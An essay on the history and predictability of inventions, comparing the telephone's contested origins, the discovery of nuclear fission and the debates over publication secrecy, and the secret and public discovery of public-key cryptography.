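The telephone came out of an attempt to improve the telegraph. Telegraph companies wanted to send several messages over one wire, because putting up more wires was expensive. One idea was to give each message its own musical pitch. At the sending end, each message would have its own vibrating reed to open and close the circuit, perhaps 200 times a second for one message and 300 for another. At the far end, a reed tuned to each pitch would respond only to its own message. Inventors called this a harmonic telegraph.

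Elisha Gray was an established electrical engineer whose company supplied Western Union, the dominant American telegraph company. Alexander Graham Bell taught speech and worked with deaf pupils. In 1874 both were trying to build a harmonic telegraph, which would send several tones over a wire at once. Speech also contains many pitches at once, so an inventor who could build such a device had a reason to think about sending a voice.

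But the reeds could not do it. Beauchamp (2010) explains in *Who Invented the Telephone?* that a current switched on and off carries a sound's pitch but loses its loudness and timbre, the quality that distinguishes one vowel from another. A loud "ah" and a soft "ee" on the same note would produce the same pulses. Bell's main insight was that the current should flow continuously, rising and falling with the vibrations of the air. He called this an undulatory current.

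Other people had tried to send sound by wire much earlier. In 1854, Charles Bourseul described a speaking telegraph in a Paris magazine. His design used a current that switched on and off, but he never built one that worked. Philipp Reis, a German scientist, built several versions of a "Telephon" between 1861 and 1864 and sent musical tones with it. According to Beauchamp, it could transmit speech if someone stretched the diaphragm more tightly or weighted a moving part, and handled the machine very carefully. So a device that was nearly a telephone had been public for more than a decade, but hardly anyone saw the small change it needed.

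Antonio Meucci, an Italian-born machinist, said he had invented a speaking telegraph in Havana in 1849 or 1850. In 1871 he filed a caveat, a notice of an invention still in progress, in the United States. He never filed a full application, and said this was because he had been injured in an explosion on the Staten Island ferry. His claim is hard to judge, because he was largely unknown until a group of Philadelphia investors backed him in the 1880s. Because American patents went to the first inventor, companies that wanted to overturn Bell's patent had a strong reason to find an earlier one. One of their candidates, Sylvanus Cushman, said that in 1851 his apparatus had let him hear frogs in a nearby swamp. Any list of the telephone's inventors probably includes some people only because the patent was so valuable.

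### What Bell and Gray filed

On 14 February 1876 Bell's lawyer filed a full patent application titled "Improvement in Telegraphy". It described a transmitter and receiver that used electromagnets. The first four claims covered ways of producing and sending an undulatory current, and the fifth covered using such a current for "transmitting vocal or other sounds". Gray's lawyer filed a caveat for a telephone with a different kind of transmitter. Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy* describes the caveat as a brief addition to other papers Gray was filing in Washington.

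Neither man had yet sent an intelligible sentence. Bell first did so on 10 March, three days after he received his patent. In a letter to his father that day, he gave the words as "Mr. Watson—come here—I want to see you". People often misquote them, as Lemley does with "Come here, Watson, I need you".

Under the first-to-invent rule, it should not have mattered whether Bell or Gray reached the patent office first. The order is disputed, though in a popular version of the story Gray lost the telephone patent because he arrived a couple of hours late. The examiner suspended Bell's application so that Gray could submit a full one and the office could decide between them. Gray's lawyer advised him to give up because Bell had sworn to his application in January. Gray cared more about his telegraph work and let the matter drop.

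### The dispute over the liquid transmitter

In Gray's transmitter, the speaker's voice moved a wire in a conducting liquid, which varied the circuit's electrical resistance and so produced an undulatory current, one that rose and fell with the voice. With a 10-volt battery, for example, the current falls from 0.1 to 0.08 amperes when the resistance rises from 100 to 125 ohms.

Bell's patent also included a passage about varying the resistance with a liquid. Beauchamp writes that it did not appear in a version Bell had notarized shortly before. Bell swore he had added it in January, before he signed. His accusers said he or his lawyers had taken the idea from Gray's caveat with help from inside the patent office. According to court documents, the examiner, Zenas Wilber, owed one of Bell's lawyers a lot of money. In April 1886 Wilber swore that he had shown Bell the caveat and accepted $100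 from him, but he had sworn the opposite six months earlier. The lawyers who drew up his confession worked for a company that Bell's firm was suing.

American Heritage's *Did Alexander Graham Bell Steal the Telephone Patent?* (2025) argues that the theft would be irrelevant even if it had happened. On this account, Bell's breakthrough came on 2 June 1875, when he realized that sound could make an electromagnet produce the current needed, and he soon returned to that design. Edwin Grosvenor, who is Bell's great-grandson, and his co-writer also point out that Bell had used liquid transmitters in an early fax machine he patented in 1875. But a cup of mercury can also serve as a simple switch, and a neighbour's letter from 1874 describes Bell using one to make and break a circuit. His earlier designs therefore do not prove that he had already thought of varying the resistance.

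The historian Bernard Finn, whom Beauchamp cites, thinks the liquid transmitter should not count in deciding who invented the telephone, because neither man's version worked well enough to be useful. That seems right about the liquid, but variable resistance mattered a great deal, because the carbon transmitters that Edison and others soon developed also relied on it, and they made the telephone a commercial success.

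Bell knew something about Gray's caveat. He admitted asking Wilber which part of his application conflicted with it, and in 1877 he told Gray that it had something to do with a wire vibrating in water. In 1875, Bell had also worried about Gray learning of Bell's work. It is reasonable to treat the undulatory current and the magnetic telephone as Bell's own work, and the liquid telephone as Gray's. It is much less certain whether Bell came to variable resistance independently.

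### Lemley and his critics

The Stanford law professor Lemley treats the telephone as a typical multiple. Bell learned from the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz's apparatus for making artificial vowel sounds, Reis had already built a transmitter, and Edison was also experimenting with currents of varying strength. Gray put the same parts together, and his receiver worked better than Bell's. Lemley thinks Bell owes his fame as much to the courts and the market as to his laboratory work. Hounshell's *Two Paths to the Telephone* (1981) also describes the telephone as an example of simultaneous invention. IPBiz's *More on the Myth of the Sole Inventor* (2016) quotes the legal scholar Lea Shaver, who calls the telephone the archetypal case.

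John Howells and Ron Katznelson attacked Lemley's evidence in *A Critique of Mark Lemley’s “The Myth of the Sole Inventor”* (IPWatchdog, 2011). Like Schmookler, they object to treating different inventions as one, and they want to compare the exact claims in the patents. For example, Lemley describes the Wright brothers and Glenn Curtiss as racing to be the first to fly. The Wrights applied for their patent in 1903, and Howells and Katznelson say Curtiss only approached the field in 1906, when he tried to sell the Wrights engines. They also say patent interferences show that simultaneous invention is extremely rare.

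Lemley (2011), in *Lemley Responds*, answered that his critics had examined only four of his 33 cases, had not disputed the telephone, and had ignored Swan's light bulb. In a rejoinder on IPWatchdog (2011), they replied that four failures out of four were reason enough to distrust the other 29. They pointed out that Lemley had implied that Alexander Fleming held patent rights over penicillin, which Fleming never patented, and said they could not find one of Lemley's quotations about James Watt in the book he cited.

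These are good reasons to check Lemley's details, but Howells and Katznelson chose which cases to examine, so the four are not a random sample. Lemley's account of the telephone is also mistaken in saying that the dispute between Bell and Gray went to the Supreme Court. According to Beauchamp, the 1879 settlement of an earlier lawsuit had already ended Gray's claim to priority. When the Supreme Court upheld Bell's patent in 1888, the three dissenting judges favoured Daniel Drawbaugh, a Pennsylvania mechanic who said he had built telephones in the 1860s.

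Howells and Katznelson's test gives no clear answer for the telephone. Judged by their apparatus, Bell's electromagnets and Gray's liquid are different inventions, but in Bell's fifth claim and Gray's caveat both men proposed to send speech by an undulatory current. Even Bell and his lawyer disagreed about which claims mattered. In January 1879 Bell wanted to rely on the first four, about the current, but the lawyer insisted on the fifth because it avoided a long argument about electrical theory. In 1881 a Boston judge accepted so broad a reading of the fifth claim that it covered every telephone, including ones with much better transmitters than Bell's. Britain's leading electrical journal called the claim "a preposterous proposition".

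The case also shows that interference figures can miss simultaneous inventions. An interference needs two inventors who both pursue a patent, and Gray at first decided to drop his. Lemley says that the two men's inventions eventually went into interference, but by then the telephone was clearly worth fighting over. Rivals with less valuable inventions would often not bother. The telephone looks like a real multiple in its aim and general principle, but a doubtful one in its apparatus.

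### What Western Union expected

The most famous evidence about what people expected from the telephone is a fake Western Union memo, supposedly from 1876. It calls a plan by Gardiner Hubbard, Bell's main backer, to put telephones in every city "idiotic on the face of it". Wondermark's *True Stuff*, a blog post that draws on research by Phil Lapsley, traces the text to a 1968 engineering journal. Richard Levine, who published it there, said he had combined two versions circulating in Boston. The post reports no trace of the memo in newspapers between 1876 and 1900. Chauncey Depew, often named as the Western Union president who received the memo, was a railroad lawyer and never held that job.

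Hubbard may well have offered to sell Bell's patent to Western Union, and the company may have refused. But the only source for the price usually quoted, $100,000, is what Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, recalled in 1915.

Depew did turn down a share in the telephone. In his 1924 memoir he wrote that Hubbard had offered him a sixth of the invention for $10,000, and that William Orton, the actual president of Western Union, had advised against it. Orton supposedly called the device a toy and said that Western Union already owned Gray's patent. Depew was recalling a conversation from nearly fifty years earlier. If it took place in late 1876, the date Wondermark gives, Western Union did not yet own the patent and bought it only the following year. Orton also disliked Hubbard, who had campaigned for a government telegraph to compete with Western Union, so he may have wanted to scare off an investor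 regardless of what he thought of the telephone.

In March 1875 Bell wrote to his parents that Orton had invited him to use Western Union's laboratory and its best electricians. Bell's apparatus could then send only simple sounds, and Orton offered no money. Western Union earned most of its income from short business messages, such as orders for stocks, and could already send four at once on a single line. A telephone used a whole line for one conversation and worked only over short distances, so in 1876 it looked like a poor substitute for the telegraph.

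Orton's company soon changed its mind. It bought Gray's patents and hired Edison to design a better transmitter. In 1878 it set up a telephone business, which quickly overtook Bell's licensees in New York and Chicago. In late 1879 it abruptly left the business, apparently to concentrate on competitors in telegraphy. Beauchamp reports that it gave Bell's company exclusive rights to its telephone patents in return for a minority stake. In *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, Hochfelder (2011) notes that historians usually date Western Union's decline from this contract. The contract is stronger evidence of a bad forecast than any of the anecdotes, because by then the company had run telephone exchanges itself.

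Bell's prediction was better. In March 1878 he told British investors that wires might connect homes, shops and factories through a central office, and that other wires would one day join the central offices of different cities. But the first commercial exchange had opened in New Haven two months earlier, so part of what he described already existed.

### The five questions

The table compares what a well-informed observer could have predicted about the calculus in 1660 and about the telephone in early 1875.

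| Question | Calculus, from 1660 | Telephone, from early 1875 |
|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | Largely predictable: general rules for tangents and areas | Predictable: carry speech by wire |
| By what means? | Partly: small increments, but probably not the general link between tangents and areas | Partly: wires, magnets and a diaphragm, but probably not a continuous current |
| When? | Only roughly, within a generation | Only roughly, within some years |
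| Who will make it? | No | Yes, as a short list |
| How will people use it, and how will it spread? | Partly: geometry, optics and motion | Poorly: most people thought of it as a kind of telegraph |

The timing of the telephone may look more predictable than it was. Gray and Bell were both sending musical tones by early 1875, which suggests that speech was close. But Reis had sent musical tones in the early 1860s, and an observer who drew the same conclusion then would have been about fifteen years too early.

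The largest difference is in how easily an observer could have predicted who would make the invention. Newton needed only books and paper, which many people had, and an observer could not have learned what he was doing from anything he bought or built. Bell and Gray needed batteries, long wires, electromagnets, skilled machinists and financial backers. The telegraph industry supplied nearly all of these, so the likely inventors were already in contact with it. By March 1875 Orton had seen both Gray's and Bell's apparatus, and Edison had been working on telegraphs for Western Union.

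The dependence on materials also limits how early an invention can come. Nobody could have built Bell's telephone before good electromagnets appeared around 1830. The calculus needed no new materials, so in principle someone could have found it at any time after Descartes and Fermat began to describe curves by equations. It took about thirty years.

Demand was a less reliable guide to what would be invented. Telegraph companies wanted to send more messages per wire, and experiments funded to meet that demand led to the telephone. But the same demand also drew the inventors away from work on transmitting speech. Gray put his telephone aside to work on his telegraph, and Hubbard told Bell that if he wanted to marry Hubbard's daughter he must "abandon your foolish telephone". An observer who tracked the funding would have picked out the right inventors but expected them to produce a better telegraph.

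## Nuclear fission and the atomic bomb

In the autumn of 1938 no physicist could have explained how to build an atomic bomb. The discovery of fission, the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two lighter ones, led physicists in Britain, Germany and the United States to warn their governments by the following summer that such a bomb might be possible.

### Early forecasts of atomic energy

*Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens 1986) shows that people had been predicting atomic energy for decades. In 1903 the chemist Frederick Soddy called the earth a storehouse of explosives that might need only a detonator. H. G. Wells put atomic bombs into a novel in 1914. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston said that turning the hydrogen in a pint of water into helium would release enough energy to drive the liner Mauretania across the Atlantic and back.

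None of them knew how to release the energy. Radioactive atoms decayed at a rate nobody had managed to change, and Soddy pointed out that the break-up of one atom did not set off the next. His 1903 warning was right about what the invention would do, but anyone who acted on it would have waited 42 years for the bomb.

Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, generally discouraged such talk. In 1932, at his laboratory in Cambridge, James Chadwick discovered the neutron, a particle with no electric charge, and John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton split lithium nuclei with a beam of protons. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than the splits released.

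On 11 September 1933 Rutherford told a meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from atoms by transforming them were moonshine. Reports of his words differ. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), the account in the journal *Nature*, has "the merest moonshine", and the Times version reprinted by Today in Science History is just as blunt. But Badash and colleagues quote a version that applied only to "the means at present at our disposal" and "our present knowledge", and that narrower claim was right. The *Nature* account also forecast that the neutron would be a very powerful research tool. Because the neutron has no charge, a nucleus does not repel it, and no high-voltage machine is needed to drive it in.

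### Szilard's chain reaction

Rutherford's remark annoyed Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled from Germany to London. By his own account, he thought of a way round the problem while crossing a street, although historians dispute the date. If a neutron entered a nucleus and made it release two neutrons, those two could enter two more nuclei and release four, then eight, and so on. This chain reaction would produce its own neutrons, so nobody would need a machine to supply the particles.

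Szilard applied for a patent in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep it secret. He did not know which element would work. In one of his examples, pairs of neutrons passed back and forth between carbon and beryllium. In another, beryllium released two neutrons for every one it absorbed, but that reaction takes in energy instead of releasing it. He named uranium and thorium in a draft claim that he then removed, but he did not suggest there that their nuclei would split in two.

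*Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) reports that Szilard warned the government of bombs many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary ones. In 1935 he proposed that physicists share dangerous results only with laboratories in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the reactions he had in mind. An official who read the patent in 1935 would have found one excellent idea among several wrong ones, with no experiment to show which was which.

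### Fission without recognition

In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome was bombarding one element after another with neutrons. Typically a nucleus absorbed a neutron and then emitted an electron, which raised its atomic number (its number of protons) by one and turned it into the next element. Uranium, element 92, was the heaviest known, so the same process should have produced element 93. Fermi's *Possible Production of Elements of Atomic Number Higher than 92* (1934) suggested that it had. But some of the uranium nuclei had split, and much of the radioactivity the group detected came from the fragments.

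The German chemist Ida Noddack, who had helped discover the element rhenium, objected the same year. Fermi had compared his product only with elements fairly close to uranium, and she said he should have compared it with all known elements. She added that it was "conceivable that the nucleus breaks up into several large fragments" (quoted by the bookseller Ptak, 2012). She was right, more than four years before the discovery of fission, but she did not test the idea or explain how a nucleus could break up. As the German Chemical Society (GDCh) notes, scientists at the time knew only of small changes in nuclei.

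Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch, who later explained fission, wrote that physicists had considered much lighter products before but had always rejected them on physical grounds. According to the accepted theory, a large charged fragment had almost no chance of getting through the electrical barrier around the nucleus. To predict fission in 1934, a forecaster would have had to trust Noddack's remark, one of many speculations about uranium, over a theory that had worked well.

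### Barium from uranium

Meitner had worked for years in Berlin with the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, studying what neutrons did to uranium, until she fled the Nazis in 1938. Later that year Hahn and Strassmann found products that seemed to be radium, element 88. The amounts were too small to see, so the chemists collected the products by adding barium, which is so chemically similar to radium that the two come out of solution together.

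Hahn and Strassmann then tried to separate the "radium" from the barium. When a mixture of the two salts crystallizes in stages, the radium normally concentrates in some of the crystals. They mixed one of their products with a known form of radium and crystallized them together. The known radium became concentrated, but their product stayed evenly spread through the barium. The product had to be barium itself, which has 36 fewer protons than uranium.

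Hahn and Strassmann could hardly believe they had found barium. In *Concerning the Existence of Alkaline Earth Metals Resulting from Neutron Irradiation* (1939), which the journal received on 22 December 1938, they wrote that as chemists they ought to rename the products. As "nuclear chemists", however, "we cannot bring ourselves yet to take such a drastic step". Since they hesitated even with the evidence in front of them, it is hard to blame anyone for failing to predict fission.

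Someone else would probably have discovered fission soon. In Paris, Irène Curie and Pavel Savitch had already found a product that closely resembled lanthanum, element 57, though they thought they could partly separate the two. Fission was therefore nearly a multiple discovery, even though almost nobody expected it.

Meitner and Frisch (1939), in *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons*, compared the nucleus to a drop of liquid. Surface tension holds the nucleus together, while the electrical repulsion between its protons pushes it apart. In uranium the two nearly balance, so the energy from a captured neutron can make the nucleus stretch and divide. The two halves repel each other and fly apart with about 200 million electronvolts of energy, roughly fifty million times the energy from burning a carbon atom. No fragment has to get through the barrier that had ruled out Noddack's suggestion.

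*Physical Evidence for the Division of Heavy Nuclei under Neutron Bombardment* (1939) describes how Frisch soon confirmed this with an electrical counter. He counted about 15 large pulses a minute with a neutron source close to a layer of uranium, and none when either was missing. The drop model came from work Niels Bohr had published in 1936 and 1937, so a theorist could have predicted fission at least a year before Hahn and Strassmann found it, but nobody did.

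### Why the number of neutrons mattered

Heavy nuclei have more neutrons per proton than medium-sized ones, so physicists had good reason to think that a splitting uranium nucleus might release neutrons. If it did, uranium could be the element Szilard had been looking for.

Let ν be the average number of neutrons that each fission releases, and f the share of them that cause another fission. Each fission then leads on average to

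k = ν × f

more. If k is 0.9, a thousand fissions lead to only about 350 in the tenth generation after them, and the reaction dies out. If k is 1.1, they lead to about 2,600, and it grows.

A chain reaction therefore continues only if f is at least 1/ν. If each fission released one neutron, every neutron would have to cause another fission, which is impossible in practice because some always escape or are absorbed by other nuclei. With two neutrons per fission, half of them have to cause another fission, and with 3.5, only 29 per cent have to.

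A bomb needs k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission, to be well above 1. If k is 2, about 80 generations are enough to split all the atoms in a kilogram of uranium. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* (1940) estimated that a neutron in pure uranium-235 would travel for 2.6 billionths of a second before causing the next fission. At that rate, 80 generations take about 200 billionths of a second.

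### From one experiment to several bomb studies

By mid-March 1939, within three months of Hahn and Strassmann's paper, laboratories in Paris and New York had independently found that fission releases neutrons. Frédéric Joliot, Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski did the work in Paris, and two teams did it at Columbia University, where Fermi and Szilard were both working. The Columbia physicists estimated about two neutrons per fission, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. In April the Paris team estimated between three and four, while the true value is about 2.5.

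In January 1939, an observer who knew about fission could have listed the next questions: whether it releases neutrons, how many, and which kind of uranium splits. The observer could also have named the laboratories equipped to answer them. But fewer were trying than people thought. Weart notes that the French believed physicists everywhere were working on the neutrons, when only Columbia was doing a similar experiment.

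The French count appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real prospect. In May, *Control of the Chain Reaction involved in Fission of the Uranium Nucleus* (Adler and von Halban, 1939) discussed the danger that a mass of uranium might explode. Scientists in several countries also warned their governments separately. George Thomson did so in Britain. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth, who did not know about his letter, wrote to the War Office. Igor Kurchatov and others wrote to the Soviet Academy of Sciences at about this time, possibly because of the French result. In the United States, Szilard and Albert Einstein prompted the government to form a uranium committee.

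But most of these physicists pictured a bomb made of tonnes of natural uranium, which could not have worked. Uranium-235, the isotope that splits most easily, makes up less than 1 per cent of the natural metal, and hardly anyone had considered separating it in quantity. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, both refugees in Britain, considered it in March 1940 and suggested that a bomb might need about a kilogram. The real amount is tens of kilograms, which an aircraft could still carry.

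Weart lists who made each discovery that remained unpublished. Groups in the United States, France, Germany and the Soviet Union all worked out that a nuclear reactor was possible if they could find a suitable moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many. He names only one source for each of the two routes to a bomb, uranium-235 and plutonium. The general idea of a reactor had more independent discoverers than the details that mattered most for a weapon.

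### The argument over publication

Szilard wanted secrecy as soon as he heard about fission in January 1939. Fermi's answer was "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that both wanted to be cautious, but to Fermi that meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, and to Szilard it meant assuming it would happen and taking precautions.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Joliot that physicists might have to stop publishing, and promised to cable if they agreed on anything. Weeks passed without a cable, and a letter from Fermi did not mention secrecy, so the French published their first result. On 15 March German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Fermi, outvoted by Szilard and Edward Teller, agreed to ask the *Physical Review* to hold back the Columbia papers.

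Szilard's group then proposed a compromise to the Paris group. Scientists would still submit papers to journals to establish who came first, but the journals would delay printing them. Meanwhile, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Two leading British physicists and a Washington laboratory that was studying fission supported the plan.

Joliot's team refused because Joliot believed in open science and his team doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement. They also needed credit for their discoveries to raise money for nuclear power, and expected that copies of their papers would reach Germany anyway. A press release had added to the confusion by wrongly claiming that the Washington laboratory had already announced their main result. The laboratory had detected different neutrons, which appear seconds after fission and are too few to sustain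 a chain reaction.

Weart thinks the plan nearly succeeded. It would probably have caused some delay, since so few laboratories were counting neutrons. But German physicists already knew about fission and could have asked the same question, so a delay of months seems more likely than one of years.

Secrecy was more effective in 1940. Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the measurement, but George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist, persuaded him to withhold it. Later that year German physicists measured carbon, wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons, and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Although they were competent scientists working on the same problem, they did not rediscover what Fermi and Anderson had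 found.

In May 1940 Louis Turner, at Princeton, worked out that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, plutonium, that should also split. Szilard persuaded him to withhold the paper. But on 15 June Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson, at Berkeley, published the first step of the same process because they had not seen its connection with fission. After protests from as far away as Britain, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send such papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. When Berkeley researchers discovered plutonium itself that winter, the details stayed out of print until after the war, according to Inference (2021).

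### What Flerov inferred from the silence

The disappearance of nuclear papers from journals was also a clue. In 1940 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov and his colleague Konstantin Petrzhak reported in the *Physical Review* that uranium nuclei occasionally split without being struck by a neutron. Ptak notes that this important paper seemed to go unnoticed after publication. In 1942 Flerov, by then a lieutenant in the Red Army, looked through recent foreign journals and found no more articles on nuclear topics. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biography, says he concluded that Western scientists were secretly working on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin. A blog post, *The dog that did not bark* (2009), dates his discovery of the missing articles to 1941.

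His inference was good, because dozens of physicists would hardly have lost interest in the most exciting subject in their field at the same time. From their silence he could infer what they were probably making and roughly who was making it, but not how. His letter may not have decided Soviet policy, since the authorities also had intelligence reports about the Western project by the time they recalled him from the front in 1943.

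Another Soviet physicist had already reached a similar view from published research, most of it from abroad. *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR* (Maslov, 1941) urged military work on atomic energy. Two months later the Soviet Academy's Radium Institute (1941) judged practical use to be "a more or less distant prospect". Experts with access to much the same journals could still disagree about how close a bomb was.

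### How the answers changed

| Question | 1932 | Autumn 1938 | Mid-1939 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will it do? | Release atomic energy, perhaps in a bomb, though leading experts doubted it | The same | Produce power, and possibly a very large explosion |
| By what means? | Unknown | Szilard expected a neutron chain reaction but had no suitable element | Fission of uranium; the materials for a practical bomb were still unclear |
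| When? | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | A reactor perhaps within years; most expected a bomb much later |
| Who will make it? | Unpredictable | Unpredictable for a bomb, though few laboratories were studying uranium with neutrons | A short list of countries with strong nuclear physics |
| How will people use it, and how will it spread? | Power and war, as Wells imagined | The same | Power and war, with several countries likely to try |

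The answers barely changed during six years of excellent research, and then one chemical result changed several of them within months. A guardian who checked the field once a year might have found nothing alarming at the end of 1938 and several official studies under way a year later. Even then, the guardian would have known less about when a bomb could be built than about the science. Badash and colleagues found that people in 1939 widely understood that a bomb was closer, but nuclear physicists expected the next generation to build it, when in fact it took six years.

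### What the experts' mistakes prove

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) use this history to argue that experts can dismiss an invention shortly before it arrives. Ord, a philosopher, writes that Szilard thought of the chain reaction the morning after Rutherford's speech, and that Fermi called a chain reaction a "remote possibility" in 1939 and was running the first one four years later. He concludes that people should not bet their lives on an eminent scientist's dismissal. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, expects no clear, universally accepted sign that AI is close to matching human abilities in general. He points out that most of the world learned about atomic weapons from the headlines about Hiroshima.

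Michael Aird agrees with much of this, but his reply, *Failures in technology forecasting* (2020), argues that the examples are weaker than they look. Citing Ord's footnotes, he points out that Rutherford's speech helped to provoke Szilard's idea, so the timing was less of a coincidence. A commenter answered that this strengthens the case for unpredictability, because Rutherford could hardly have expected his dismissal to have that effect.

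Both sides give Szilard's idea too much weight. None of the reactions in his patent would have worked, so the idea did not prove Rutherford wrong. Hahn and Strassmann made the missing discovery without looking for a chain reaction, and they would presumably have found barium even if Szilard had never heard of the speech. Rutherford's claim about "present knowledge" stayed true for five years, but it would have badly misled anyone who took it as a forecast for the twelve years after the speech.

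Aird also mentions that Rutherford may have deliberately played down a potential weapon. In 1916 Rutherford had said he hoped nobody would release atomic energy until people had learned to live in peace, which fits that theory. But he had told a friend privately that if atomic disintegration were feasible it would have happened long ago, and that he slept soundly, so he probably meant what he said in 1933.

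When someone asked Fermi what he meant by a remote possibility, he said ten per cent. The physicist Isidor Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means that we may die of it. Aird suggests that Fermi may have been well calibrated, meaning that about one in ten of the things he called ten per cent likely would happen, but one event cannot settle that. A commenter objected that even ten per cent shows Fermi lacked most of the information he needed. That is true, but his own laboratory supplied an important part of it within weeks by counting neutrons.

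A forecast of ten per cent was useful to a guardian, because preparing for such a destructive weapon becomes worthwhile at a far lower probability. The guardian could not have learned this from the words "remote possibility", and so should have asked what the probability was and which experiment would change it.

Hiroshima is weaker evidence than Yudkowsky suggests. Aird points out that the bomb project was so secret that Harry Truman did not learn of it until he became president, and that Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union had their own programmes. Newspapers had discussed atomic explosions in 1939. The public's surprise in 1945 therefore shows mainly that wartime secrecy worked.

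Aird's best objection is that Ord and Yudkowsky probably found their examples by looking for failures or remembering striking ones. They could have found a few such cases whether experts were right 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. The commenter Daniel Kokotajlo replied that this matters less if the pool of technologies is small. If there have been only a hundred really important technologies, and aircraft and nuclear weapons both took nearly everyone by surprise, then the chance of another such surprise is at least about 2 per cent per technology, a rough figure but one that a guardian could not ignore.

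The selection also leaves out Soddy and Wells, who took atomic energy seriously decades before it arrived. Their forecasts came too early, and anyone who relied on them would have been on alert since before the First World War. The fission case shows that a leading expert can be badly wrong a few years before an invention. Estimating how often that happens requires a set of forecasts that were not chosen because they failed.

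## Secret discoveries found again: public-key cryptography and software flaws

The physicists who withheld papers in 1940 did not yet know whether a bomb would work. An agency that has already made a secret discovery should find forecasting easier, because it knows the thing is possible and how to do it. It only has to guess whether and when others will find it. Intelligence agencies have faced this problem with public-key cryptography, a mathematical idea, and with software flaws.

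### Encryption without a shared secret

Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages first had to share a secret key, which scrambled and unscrambled the text. Armies had to make, transport and guard huge quantities of these keys. In public-key cryptography the recipient has two keys. Anybody can use the public one to encrypt a message, but only the private one, which the recipient never sends to anyone, can decrypt it.

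Public-key cryptography depends on calculations that are easy to do but very hard to reverse. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers in an instant, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to recover sufficiently large primes from their product.

In a small example, the recipient picks the primes 3 and 5, which are far too small for real use, and publishes their product, 15. To send the number 2, the sender raises it to the 15th power to get 32,768, divides that by 15 and sends the remainder, 8. The recipient uses the primes to work out a private number, 7, which is chosen so that 15 × 7 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (5 − 1), or 8. The recipient then raises the 8 they received to the 7th power to get 2,097,152, and dividing that by 15 leaves a remainder of 2, the original message. An eavesdropper would have to split 15 into its primes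 to find the 7.

### What GCHQ found

James Ellis worked for the part of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, that protected government communications. He recalls in *The history of Non-Secret Encryption* that in the 1960s everyone, including him, thought it obvious that secure communication required a shared secret, so nobody had any reason to look for an alternative.

Ellis changed his mind after reading a 1944 Bell Telephone report by an author he could not identify. It described a proposed system in which the recipient of a call would add noise to the line. An eavesdropper would hear only the noise, but the recipient could subtract it because they had made it. The system was impractical, but it needed no key. Ellis realized that it worked because the recipient took part in the encryption.

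One night in bed he wondered whether ordinary encrypted messages could work in the same way, and within minutes he had proved that they could in principle. His proof, which he wrote up in January 1970, used three enormous tables that anyone could own:

1. The recipient picks a random number k, looks it up in the first table and sends the entry, x.
2. The sender looks up x and the message together in the second table and sends back the result.
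3. The recipient looks up that result together with k in the third table and finds the message.

If the tables are large and random enough, nobody can work backwards from x to k. But Ellis didn't know how to replace the tables with a practical calculation, and he worried that it might be mathematically impossible. His number theory was weak, so he left the problem to colleagues. In November 1973 Clifford Cocks proposed the method with primes.

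Two months later Malcolm Williamson proposed a different scheme, in which the two people had to exchange three messages. He later found a simpler one, now called key exchange. For example, two people agree openly on the numbers 3 and 17. One secretly picks 4 and the other secretly picks 6. They work out 3<sup>4</sup> and 3<sup>6</sup>, divide by 17, and send each other the remainders, 13 and 15. Each then raises the number they received to their own secret power, divides by 17 again, and takes the remainder. Both get 16, which they can use as a key. With much larger numbers, an eavesdropper who saw every message could not feasibly work out the key.

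### The same ideas in public

Ralph Merkle, a student at Berkeley, came close to the idea in the autumn of 1974. In his scheme, one person sends a very large number of puzzles, each containing a different key. The recipient picks one at random, solves it and announces which one it was. An eavesdropper would have to solve half of the puzzles, on average, to find the right one. A referee told a journal that Merkle's paper was outside the mainstream of cryptography, and it did not appear until 1978.

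Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, at Stanford, presented the general idea of public-key cryptography in June 1976 and published their key-exchange method that November. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), then looked for a practical method and had one by April 1977. It is known as RSA, from their initials, and Ellis calls its differences from Cocks's method superficial.

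| Step | At GCHQ | In public | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General idea | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, June 1976 | 6 years 5 months |
| Method using primes | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Key exchange | Williamson, August 1976 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 3 months |

The last gap is misleadingly short. Ellis says Williamson wrote up key exchange long after he thought of it, so the real gap may have been a year or two.

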